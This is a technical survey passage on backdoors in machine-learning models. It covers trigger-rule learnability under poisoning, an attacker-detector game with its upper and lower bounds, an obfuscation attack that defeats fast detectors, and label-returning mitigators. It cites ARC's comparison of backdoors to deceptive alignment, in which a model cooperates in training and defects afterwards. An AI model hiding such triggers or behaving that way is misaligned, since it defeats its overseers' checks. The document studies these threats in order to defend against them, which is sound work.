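A backdoor is harder to hide when the attacker can only poison the data. As the section on training-time defences explained, a defender with enough labelled examples can recover such an attacker's trigger rule. To prove this, Kaneko writes the rule as a function $V$, with $V(x)=1$ if $x$ carries the trigger and $V(x)=0$ otherwise. Training counts as poisoning-based if it depends on $V$ only through a sample $S$ of pairs $(x_i,V(x_i))$. The inputs $x_i$ must be independent draws from the distribution used to evaluate the backdoor, and the architecture, starting weights and random numbers must not depend on $V$.

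Let $F(M,x)=1$ if model $M$ shows the backdoor behaviour on $x$, and assume that this is easy to check. Suppose the trained model misses a fraction $e_1$ of triggered inputs and shows the behaviour on a fraction $e_0$ of the others. The lemma considers the function

$$h_S(x)=F(\text{Train}(S),x)$$

and states that

$$\Pr[h_S(x)\ne V(x)]\le e_1\Pr[V(x)=1]+e_0\Pr[V(x)=0]\le\max(e_0,e_1).$$

The proof follows almost directly from the definitions. Training uses $V$ only through $S$, so the procedure that outputs $h_S$ learns $V$ from labelled examples. $h_S$ is wrong exactly where the backdoor fails or misfires, and the bound averages those two error rates.

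Applying this to a classifier requires care with $F$. Kaneko's language models respond to the trigger with a fixed sentence, so an active backdoor is easy to see. But a digit classifier may output $t$ because $t$ is the correct label. The lemma still applies if the distribution contains only inputs whose correct label is not $t$.

In the secret-key experiments described earlier, the attacker's models distinguished new triggered inputs from untriggered ones with 86–94% accuracy after training on 10,000 triggered examples of the learnable rule. The defender's models reached 85–93%. With the hard rule, the attacker's models did no better than chance on new inputs but reached 82–87% on their training examples, so they had memorised many of those examples without learning the rule.

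The lemma requires labelled examples, which is a serious limitation here because access to the weights doesn't provide them. A defender who has inputs known to activate a backdoor already knows that the model contains one, so the lemma doesn't help decide whether an unfamiliar model is backdoored.

Kaneko tested whether the defender could get the labels from the model itself. The rule marked an input as triggered if it contained all of $k$ secret strings. Piccolo, an existing search method, suggested candidate strings, and the backdoored model's responses supplied the labels. For $k\le2$, the defender needed about as many examples as with the true labels, and for $k$ from 3 to 8 about three times as many. At $k=9$ some runs failed even with 10,000 examples, and at $k=10$ most did. Kaneko also gave the search the attacker's fixed response as its target, which a real defender might not know.

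### Why the results are compatible

The lemma is compatible with the undetectability theorems, because in those attacks the secret enters through the random numbers or the weights. As a consistency check, Kaneko notes that if an attacker could efficiently compute the tampered random numbers from labelled examples of a hard-to-learn rule, the whole procedure would learn that rule efficiently, which contradicts the assumption that it is hard to learn.

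Recovering a trigger rule is also a different task from detecting a backdoor. In the random Fourier feature backdoor, Activate adds the key to the input. Anyone who sees an input before and after activation can find the key by subtraction, although no efficient test could have detected the backdoor beforehand. In the signature backdoor, someone who reads the weights may be able to check whether an input carries a valid signature but can't produce one.

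The lemma doesn't settle whether poisoning alone can create a white-box undetectable backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues think it probably can't, because spectral methods are designed to detect the traces that poisoning leaves. This is weak evidence, since a spectral defence failed against simple dirty-label attacks in experiments by Khaddaj and colleagues.

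## Deciding whether a given input activates a backdoor

A user who can't tell whether a model is backdoored may still be able to tell whether a particular input activates a backdoor. The undetectability theorems of the previous section don't rule this out, because they concern tests that are given a model but no triggered input. In *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) turn the question into a game between an attacker and a detector. The attacker may change the model in any way, not only through its training data. The detector has a full description of the model and must accept or reject one input.

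### The moves of the game

Inputs are strings of $n$ bits and labels are 0 or 1. The original function and the backdoored one must both belong to a known class $H$.

1. The attacker chooses a distribution $D$ and an original function $f\in H$.
2. Chance draws the trigger $x^*$ from $D$.
3. The attacker, who has now seen $x^*$, chooses a backdoored function $f^*\in H$. It is valid if
$$\Pr_{x\sim D}[f^*(x)\ne f(x)]\le\varepsilon\quad\text{and}\quad f^*(x^*)\ne f(x^*).$$
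4. A fair coin decides whether the detector receives $f$ with a fresh input $x$ from $D$, or $f^*$ with $x^*$. The detector should accept the first pair and reject the second.

Here the trigger is a single input, not a function $\tau$ that alters many inputs. The attacker knows the detection method in advance. The detector can draw more inputs from $D$, but it can label them only with the function it received, which may be backdoored. If the attacker's $f^*$ is not valid, the detector wins whenever it receives the pair containing $f^*$.

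The class $H$ is $\varepsilon$-defendable with confidence $1-\delta$ if some detector wins with probability at least $1-\delta$ against every attacker. A detector that guesses at random wins with probability $1/2$.

### Why the trigger comes between the attacker's two choices

Christiano and colleagues show why the order matters with a class of indicator functions, each returning 1 on a single input and 0 on all others. For $n=10$, there are 1,024 inputs and 1,024 such functions, and we take $D$ to be uniform. The VC dimension of this class is only 1.

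Suppose the attacker could see $x^*$ before choosing $f$. The attacker could then let $f$ return 1 only at $x^*$, and $f^*$ return 1 only at another random input. The two functions differ on two inputs out of 1,024, or 0.2%. In both cases the detector receives an indicator function for a random input and a second, unrelated random input. (A small adjustment covers the case in which the two inputs coincide.) The cases look identical, so no detector can do better than guessing. This attacker has removed an existing backdoor from $f$ instead of adding one.

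In the real game, the attacker must choose $f$ first. Suppose $f$ returns 1 at the input $a$. The trigger almost certainly differs from $a$, so $f(x^*)=0$ and a valid $f^*$ must be the one function in the class that returns 1 at $x^*$. The detector can therefore reject whenever the function returns 1 on the given input. It makes a mistake only if the random draw is $a$, so it wins with probability $1-1/1{,}024$, or about 99.9%.

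An attacker who could choose the trigger freely would also defeat every detector in this example, because they could still pick it at random and then choose $f$. The game comes from research on AI alignment. The Alignment Research Center's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* compares a backdoored function to a model that cooperates during training and stops cooperating on inputs that suggest training is over, and acknowledges that such inputs would not be random.

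### What a detector with unlimited time can achieve

Write $d$ for the VC dimension of $H$. Christiano and colleagues prove that the best confidence any detector can guarantee is

$$\max\left(\tfrac12,\ 1-\Theta(d\,\varepsilon)\right).$$

The proof shows that some detector wins with probability at least $1-15d\varepsilon$, and that no detector can guarantee a winning probability above the larger of $1/2$ and $1-(d-1)\varepsilon/2$.

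The detector adapts the voting method of Hanneke and colleagues from data poisoning:

1. Draw $m-1$ inputs from $D$ and label them with the function received.
2. Use these examples to predict the label of the suspect input.
3. Repeat with fresh samples until there are $r$ predictions.
4. Reject the input if more than half of the predictions differ from the function's actual output on it.

For the second step, Christiano and colleagues use a prediction method due to Haussler, Littlestone and Warmuth. Its error rate on a random input is at most $d/m$ for every function in $H$. They set $m$ to about $1/(5\varepsilon)$. A larger sample would give better predictions but would also be more likely to contain an input on which $f$ and $f^*$ differ.

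Suppose first that the detector received $f$. Each prediction is wrong with probability at most $d/m$. The predictions all concern the same input, so a difficult input could make most of them wrong at once, however many there are. By Markov's inequality, the probability that more than half are wrong is at most $2d/m$.

Now suppose the detector received $f^*$. The predictions should match $f(x^*)$ and so differ from $f^*(x^*)$. Each sample contains an input on which the two functions differ with probability at most $(m-1)\varepsilon\le1/5$. Samples are independent, so the probability that a quarter or more of them contain such an input is at most $e^{-r/200}$, which the detector can make arbitrarily small by taking more votes. All other samples are exactly what $f$ would have produced. Since the attacker chose $f$ before $x^*$ was drawn at random, the predictor's error rate of $d/m$ applies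 to the trigger as well, and the probability that predictor error makes a quarter or more of the predictions wrong is at most $4d/m$. Averaging the two cases gives an error of about $3d/m$, which is below $15d\varepsilon$.

For $d=100$ and $\varepsilon=10^{-6}$, each sample has about 200,000 examples and $d/m$ is 0.05%. The false-alarm rate is at most 0.1% and the miss rate is about 0.2%, so the average error is about 0.15%. With $r=2{,}000$, the term $e^{-r/200}$ adds only 0.002 percentage points to this average. The detector needs 400 million labelled examples in total, although the model supplies the labels.

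The lower bound uses $d$ inputs that $H$ can label in every possible way. Let $D$ give $d-1$ of them probability $\varepsilon$ each and put the rest of its weight on the last one. The attacker labels the rare inputs at random to get $f$. If $x^*$ is one of them, the attacker flips its label and changes nothing else. A random labelling with one label flipped is still random, so the detector can only guess. A rare input comes up with probability $(d-1)\varepsilon$ and a guess is wrong half the time, so the error is at least $(d-1)\varepsilon/2$. In the numerical example this is about 0.005%, one-thirtieth of the detector's bound.

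### What a fast detector can achieve

The method of Haussler, Littlestone and Warmuth takes exponential time. A class is efficiently defendable if there is a polynomial $p$ such that, for every $\delta>0$ and every $\varepsilon<1/p(n,1/\delta)$, some detector wins with probability at least $1-\delta$ and runs in time polynomial in $n$ and $1/\delta$. The definition must limit $\varepsilon$ because the lower bound applies to polynomial-time detectors too.

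Every efficiently learnable class is efficiently defendable. If a polynomial-time algorithm can learn $H$ from random examples to any desired accuracy, it can replace the slow prediction method. Christiano and colleagues set both its error rate and its failure probability to $\delta/12$, so each prediction is wrong with probability at most $\delta/6$. Slightly more than $200\ln(1/\delta)$ votes then keep the total error below $\delta$. For $\delta=1\%$, this takes 922 votes. The limit on $\varepsilon$ ensures that the changed inputs are rare enough for most training samples to miss them.

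**Defendable but not learnable classes.** The converse, that every defendable class is efficiently learnable, fails in the random-oracle model, where every program can query the same random function. In one counterexample, each function in $H$ has its own key and computes its label by querying the oracle on the key followed by the input. With high probability, any two of these functions differ on about half of all inputs, so the attacker has no valid $f^*$ if $D$ spreads its weight widely. If $D$ concentrates on a few inputs, changing the label of even one of them makes the disagreement exceed $\varepsilon$. A detector that always accepts therefore wins almost every game, but no polynomial-time algorithm can learn the functions.

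This defence is trivial because no attack is possible. Christiano and colleagues therefore allow each function to have one exceptional input, whose label is given separately in the function's description. The attacker then always has a valid move, but the detector can find the exceptional input in the description and reject it. The class is still not efficiently learnable.

Polynomial-size Boolean circuits are not efficiently defendable if one-way functions and efficient indistinguishability obfuscation both exist. Indistinguishability obfuscation rewrites circuits so that nobody can efficiently tell apart the rewritten versions of two similarly sized circuits that compute the same function.

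The attack starts from a pseudorandom function, whose outputs look random to anyone without its key. The attacker obfuscates a circuit for this function to get $f$. After seeing $x^*$, the attacker "punctures" the key, which removes the information needed to compute the output at $x^*$ but leaves every other output unchanged. The attacker then builds a circuit containing the punctured key and the wrong answer for $x^*$, and obfuscates this circuit to get $f^*$. The two functions differ on one of the $2^n$ inputs.

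The proof that no efficient detector can tell the circuits for $f$ and $f^*$ apart uses a third circuit, which contains the punctured key and the correct answer for $x^*$. This circuit computes the same function as $f$, so an efficient detector can't distinguish the two once they are obfuscated. It differs from the circuit for $f^*$ only in one stored bit, and the correct value of that bit looks random without the full key. An efficient detector therefore can't do noticeably better than guessing at telling $f$ from $f^*$.

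A detector with unlimited time would win almost always. Circuits with descriptions of a million bits have a VC dimension of at most a million, so for $n=100$ the bound $15d\varepsilon$ is about $10^{-23}$. The obstacle is entirely computational and would disappear if the detector had the original key, so ARC suggests studying games in which the defender can see how the attacker built the model. *Safe distillation with a powerful untrusted AI* changes the game differently, by letting the defender query the correct function before deployment and demand proofs from a powerful but untrusted AI. This makes all polynomial-size circuits defendable against a uniformly random trigger.

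**Decision trees.** A decision tree checks one input bit at a time until it reaches a leaf, which gives the label. If $D$ is uniform, an input that passes through $k$ different bits on the way shares its leaf with a fraction $2^{-k}$ of all inputs. For trees with at most $s$ leaves, the detector evaluates the tree once and rejects the input if

$$2^{-k}\le\frac{\delta}{s}.$$

With 1,000 leaves and $\delta=1\%$, it rejects inputs that pass through 17 or more different bits.

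False alarms are rare because a tree has at most $s$ leaves, and the leaves with probability at most $\delta/s$ therefore have a total probability of at most $\delta$. To see why the detector catches triggers, let $k$ and $k^*$ be the numbers of bits that $f$ and $f^*$ check on $x^*$. The two trees disagree on $x^*$, so they disagree on every input that reaches the same two leaves. A uniform input reaches both with probability at least $2^{-k-k^*}$, so a valid $f^*$ must satisfy $2^{-k-k^*}\le\varepsilon$. Usually $2^{-k}$ is above $\delta/s$. If $\varepsilon<\delta^2/s^2$ as well, then $2^{-k^*}$ is below $\delta/s$ and the detector rejects. In the example, this means $\varepsilon$ must be below $10^{-10}$.

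This detector uses no random examples and no retraining. Christiano and colleagues call such methods mechanistic because they examine how the function computed its answer. Extending the idea to Boolean formulas is harder. Looking for inputs that produce unusual patterns at the formula's gates can fail, since Thomas Read found a formula that has a single backdoored input but whose gates each receive every possible pattern at least an eighth of the time.

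Christiano and colleagues conjecture that, even without a random oracle, some class of efficiently computable functions is efficiently defendable but not efficiently learnable if one-way functions exist. They also ask whether circuits of logarithmic depth are efficiently defendable. If so, these circuits would be a natural example of such a class, because they are not efficiently learnable under a standard assumption about computing cube roots modulo large composite numbers. Both problems still appear to be open.

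### Returning a label instead of an alarm

A user whose detector rejects an input still has no label for it. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) studies defenders that return a good label without checking for a backdoor. A local mitigator receives one input and returns one label, while a global mitigator returns a new model. Both can query the suspect model.

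The output has to be accurate on average and must also be canonical, which means that it is essentially the same whichever sufficiently accurate model the attacker supplied. For real-valued labels, there must be a function $g_D$, fixed before the attacker supplies the model, such that the local mitigator's answer $M(x^*)$ satisfies

$$\Pr\big[\,|M(x^*)-g_D(x^*)|>\delta\,\big]\le\text{a negligible amount}$$

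for every input $x^*$. The attacker may choose $x^*$. The canonical label can still be wrong at some inputs, but the attacker cannot decide which ones.

Suppose inputs are uniform on $[0,1]$ and the correct label of $x$ is $2x$. The attacker's model is correct except between 0.295 and 0.305, where it returns 100. To label $x^*=0.3$, the mitigator might query the model at 0.5 and 0.9, get 1.0 and 1.8, and extend the line through these values to 0.3, which gives the correct label, 0.6. The corrupted interval contains 1% of inputs, so if each query point is marginally uniform, at most 2% of pairs include a corrupted point. The mitigator repeats this with new pairs and takes the median, which a few wrong answers don't change. Randomised smoothing would instead query points close to 0.3, where the attacker has corrupted the model's outputs.

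In $n$ dimensions, the mitigator samples two points on a line through $x^*$ so that each point on its own is uniformly distributed over the input region. The region must be convex. The number of queries does not depend on $n$, whereas learning a linear function from scratch takes at least on the order of $n$ examples. However, extrapolating from the two points to $x^*$ magnifies small errors. An answer accurate to within $\delta$ requires a model accurate to within $\delta/(20n)$ on most inputs, so with 50 dimensions the error can grow a thousandfold. A similar method works for polynomials, but the errors grow much faster.

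The global mitigator works for two-label functions of $n$ bits that are weighted sums of parities, whose nonzero weights are all at least $\tau$ in absolute value. A parity records whether an even or odd number of chosen bits are set. A sufficiently accurate model must give large weights to the same parities, whatever its backdoor does. The mitigator identifies those parities by querying the model, then re-estimates their weights from clean labelled examples. The model's error must be at most $(\tau/12)^2$. For decision trees of depth 6 on 64 bits, $\tau=1/32$ and the limit is about seven errors per million inputs.

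These methods assume a uniform distribution of inputs and a known kind of labelling function. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues explain that no method of this kind can work for every distribution and be more efficient than training a new model, because query access to a function doesn't, in general, make it easier to learn.

| | Christiano and colleagues | Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
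| Output | accept or reject | a label or a new model |
| Who chooses $D$ | the attacker | nature |
| Who chooses $x^*$ | chance | the attacker |
| Access to the model | full description | queries only |
| Correct labels | match a function in $H$ exactly | may be noisy |
| Clean labelled examples | none | used by some methods |

A local mitigator can run entirely after the input arrives. A result about adversarial examples gives another reason to defend at that stage. In *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?*, Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss (2025) construct generative tasks where, under cryptographic assumptions, a defender who does extra computation after seeing the input can resist attackers who would defeat any fixed model published with the same training budget.

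### Does the game describe a poisoned ERM learner?

A poisoned training run produces one fixed classifier $f^*$, and the attacker then uses inputs that activate its backdoor. In the game, however, the attacker builds a different $f^*$ for each random $x^*$. If $f^*$ is fixed and valid, a random $x^*$ has probability at most $\varepsilon$ of being an input on which $f^*$ differs from $f$. Missing all such inputs would lower a detector's overall win probability by at most $\varepsilon/2$. The theorem allows a loss of up to $15d\varepsilon$, so it guarantees nothing about any particular backdoored model.

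The guarantee does apply if the attacker draws the trigger at random from many marks that ordinary inputs carry. Suppose every input has one of a million equally likely serial numbers, and the attacker draws one at random and reverses the model's output on all inputs that have it. Then $\varepsilon=10^{-6}$, and for a class with VC dimension 100 the detector's average error is at most about 0.15%. The guarantee doesn't cover an attacker who deliberately chooses the serial number.

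Most triggers in earlier sections produce inputs with probability zero under $D$, so the game never draws them. In the running example, $f=(1,0)$ and $f^*=(1,2)$ agree on both ordinary inputs, so $\varepsilon$ is zero, but the triggered input $(-1,1)$ is never $x^*$. Suppose a user runs the voting detector on it anyway, retraining linear classifiers on ordinary inputs labelled by $f^*$. If the learner picks the boundary furthest from the training points, it returns $(1,0)$, which labels $(-1,1)$ as $-1$. The detector then rejects the input because $f^*$ gives it a different label. If the learner breaks ties in favour of $(1,2)$, the detector accepts the input.

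The local mitigator also fails here, even though it allows the attacker to choose $x^*$. It needs two data points that lie on a line with the suspect input, but all ordinary inputs lie on the horizontal axis, and a line through $(-1,1)$ meets that axis at most once.

The required $\varepsilon$ is also much smaller than the usual differences between trained classifiers. In the FLIP experiment on trucks, the poisoned network's clean accuracy was 3.1 percentage points below the clean network's, so the two disagreed on at least 3.1% of ordinary inputs. At $\varepsilon=0.031$, the bound $1-15d\varepsilon$ is better than guessing only if the VC dimension $d$ is 1, and ARC notes that a neural network's VC dimension is similar to its number of parameters.

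Sampling error alone can cause this problem. With $n_c$ clean examples and constants set to one, two classifiers that fit the data may each have an error of about $d/n_c$, so they may disagree on a fraction $2d/n_c$ of inputs. If we set $\varepsilon$ to this fraction, the bound is better than guessing only if $n_c>60d^2$. For $d=100$, this requires more than 600,000 clean examples, and an average error of 0.15% requires 200 million.

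Comparing $f^*$ with a version of itself that lacks only the backdoor avoids these figures, provided that this version belongs to $H$. Then $\varepsilon$ counts only triggered inputs, but the problem of the fixed trigger remains. ARC also argues that $\varepsilon$ should be small in deceptive alignment, because training would correct frequent bad behaviour. This argument does not apply to poisoning, where training on the labels reinforces the bad behaviour.

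The result on circuits may overstate how hard detection is when the backdoor comes from poisoning. Its attacker writes the obfuscated circuit directly, whereas an attacker who only poisons labels, as Kaneko points out, never chooses the function directly. But Kaneko's method for recovering the trigger rule needs labelled examples, and the detector in the game has only one suspect input, which may not be triggered. Kaneko's result therefore does not show that a fast detector can win the game against models backdoored by poisoning.
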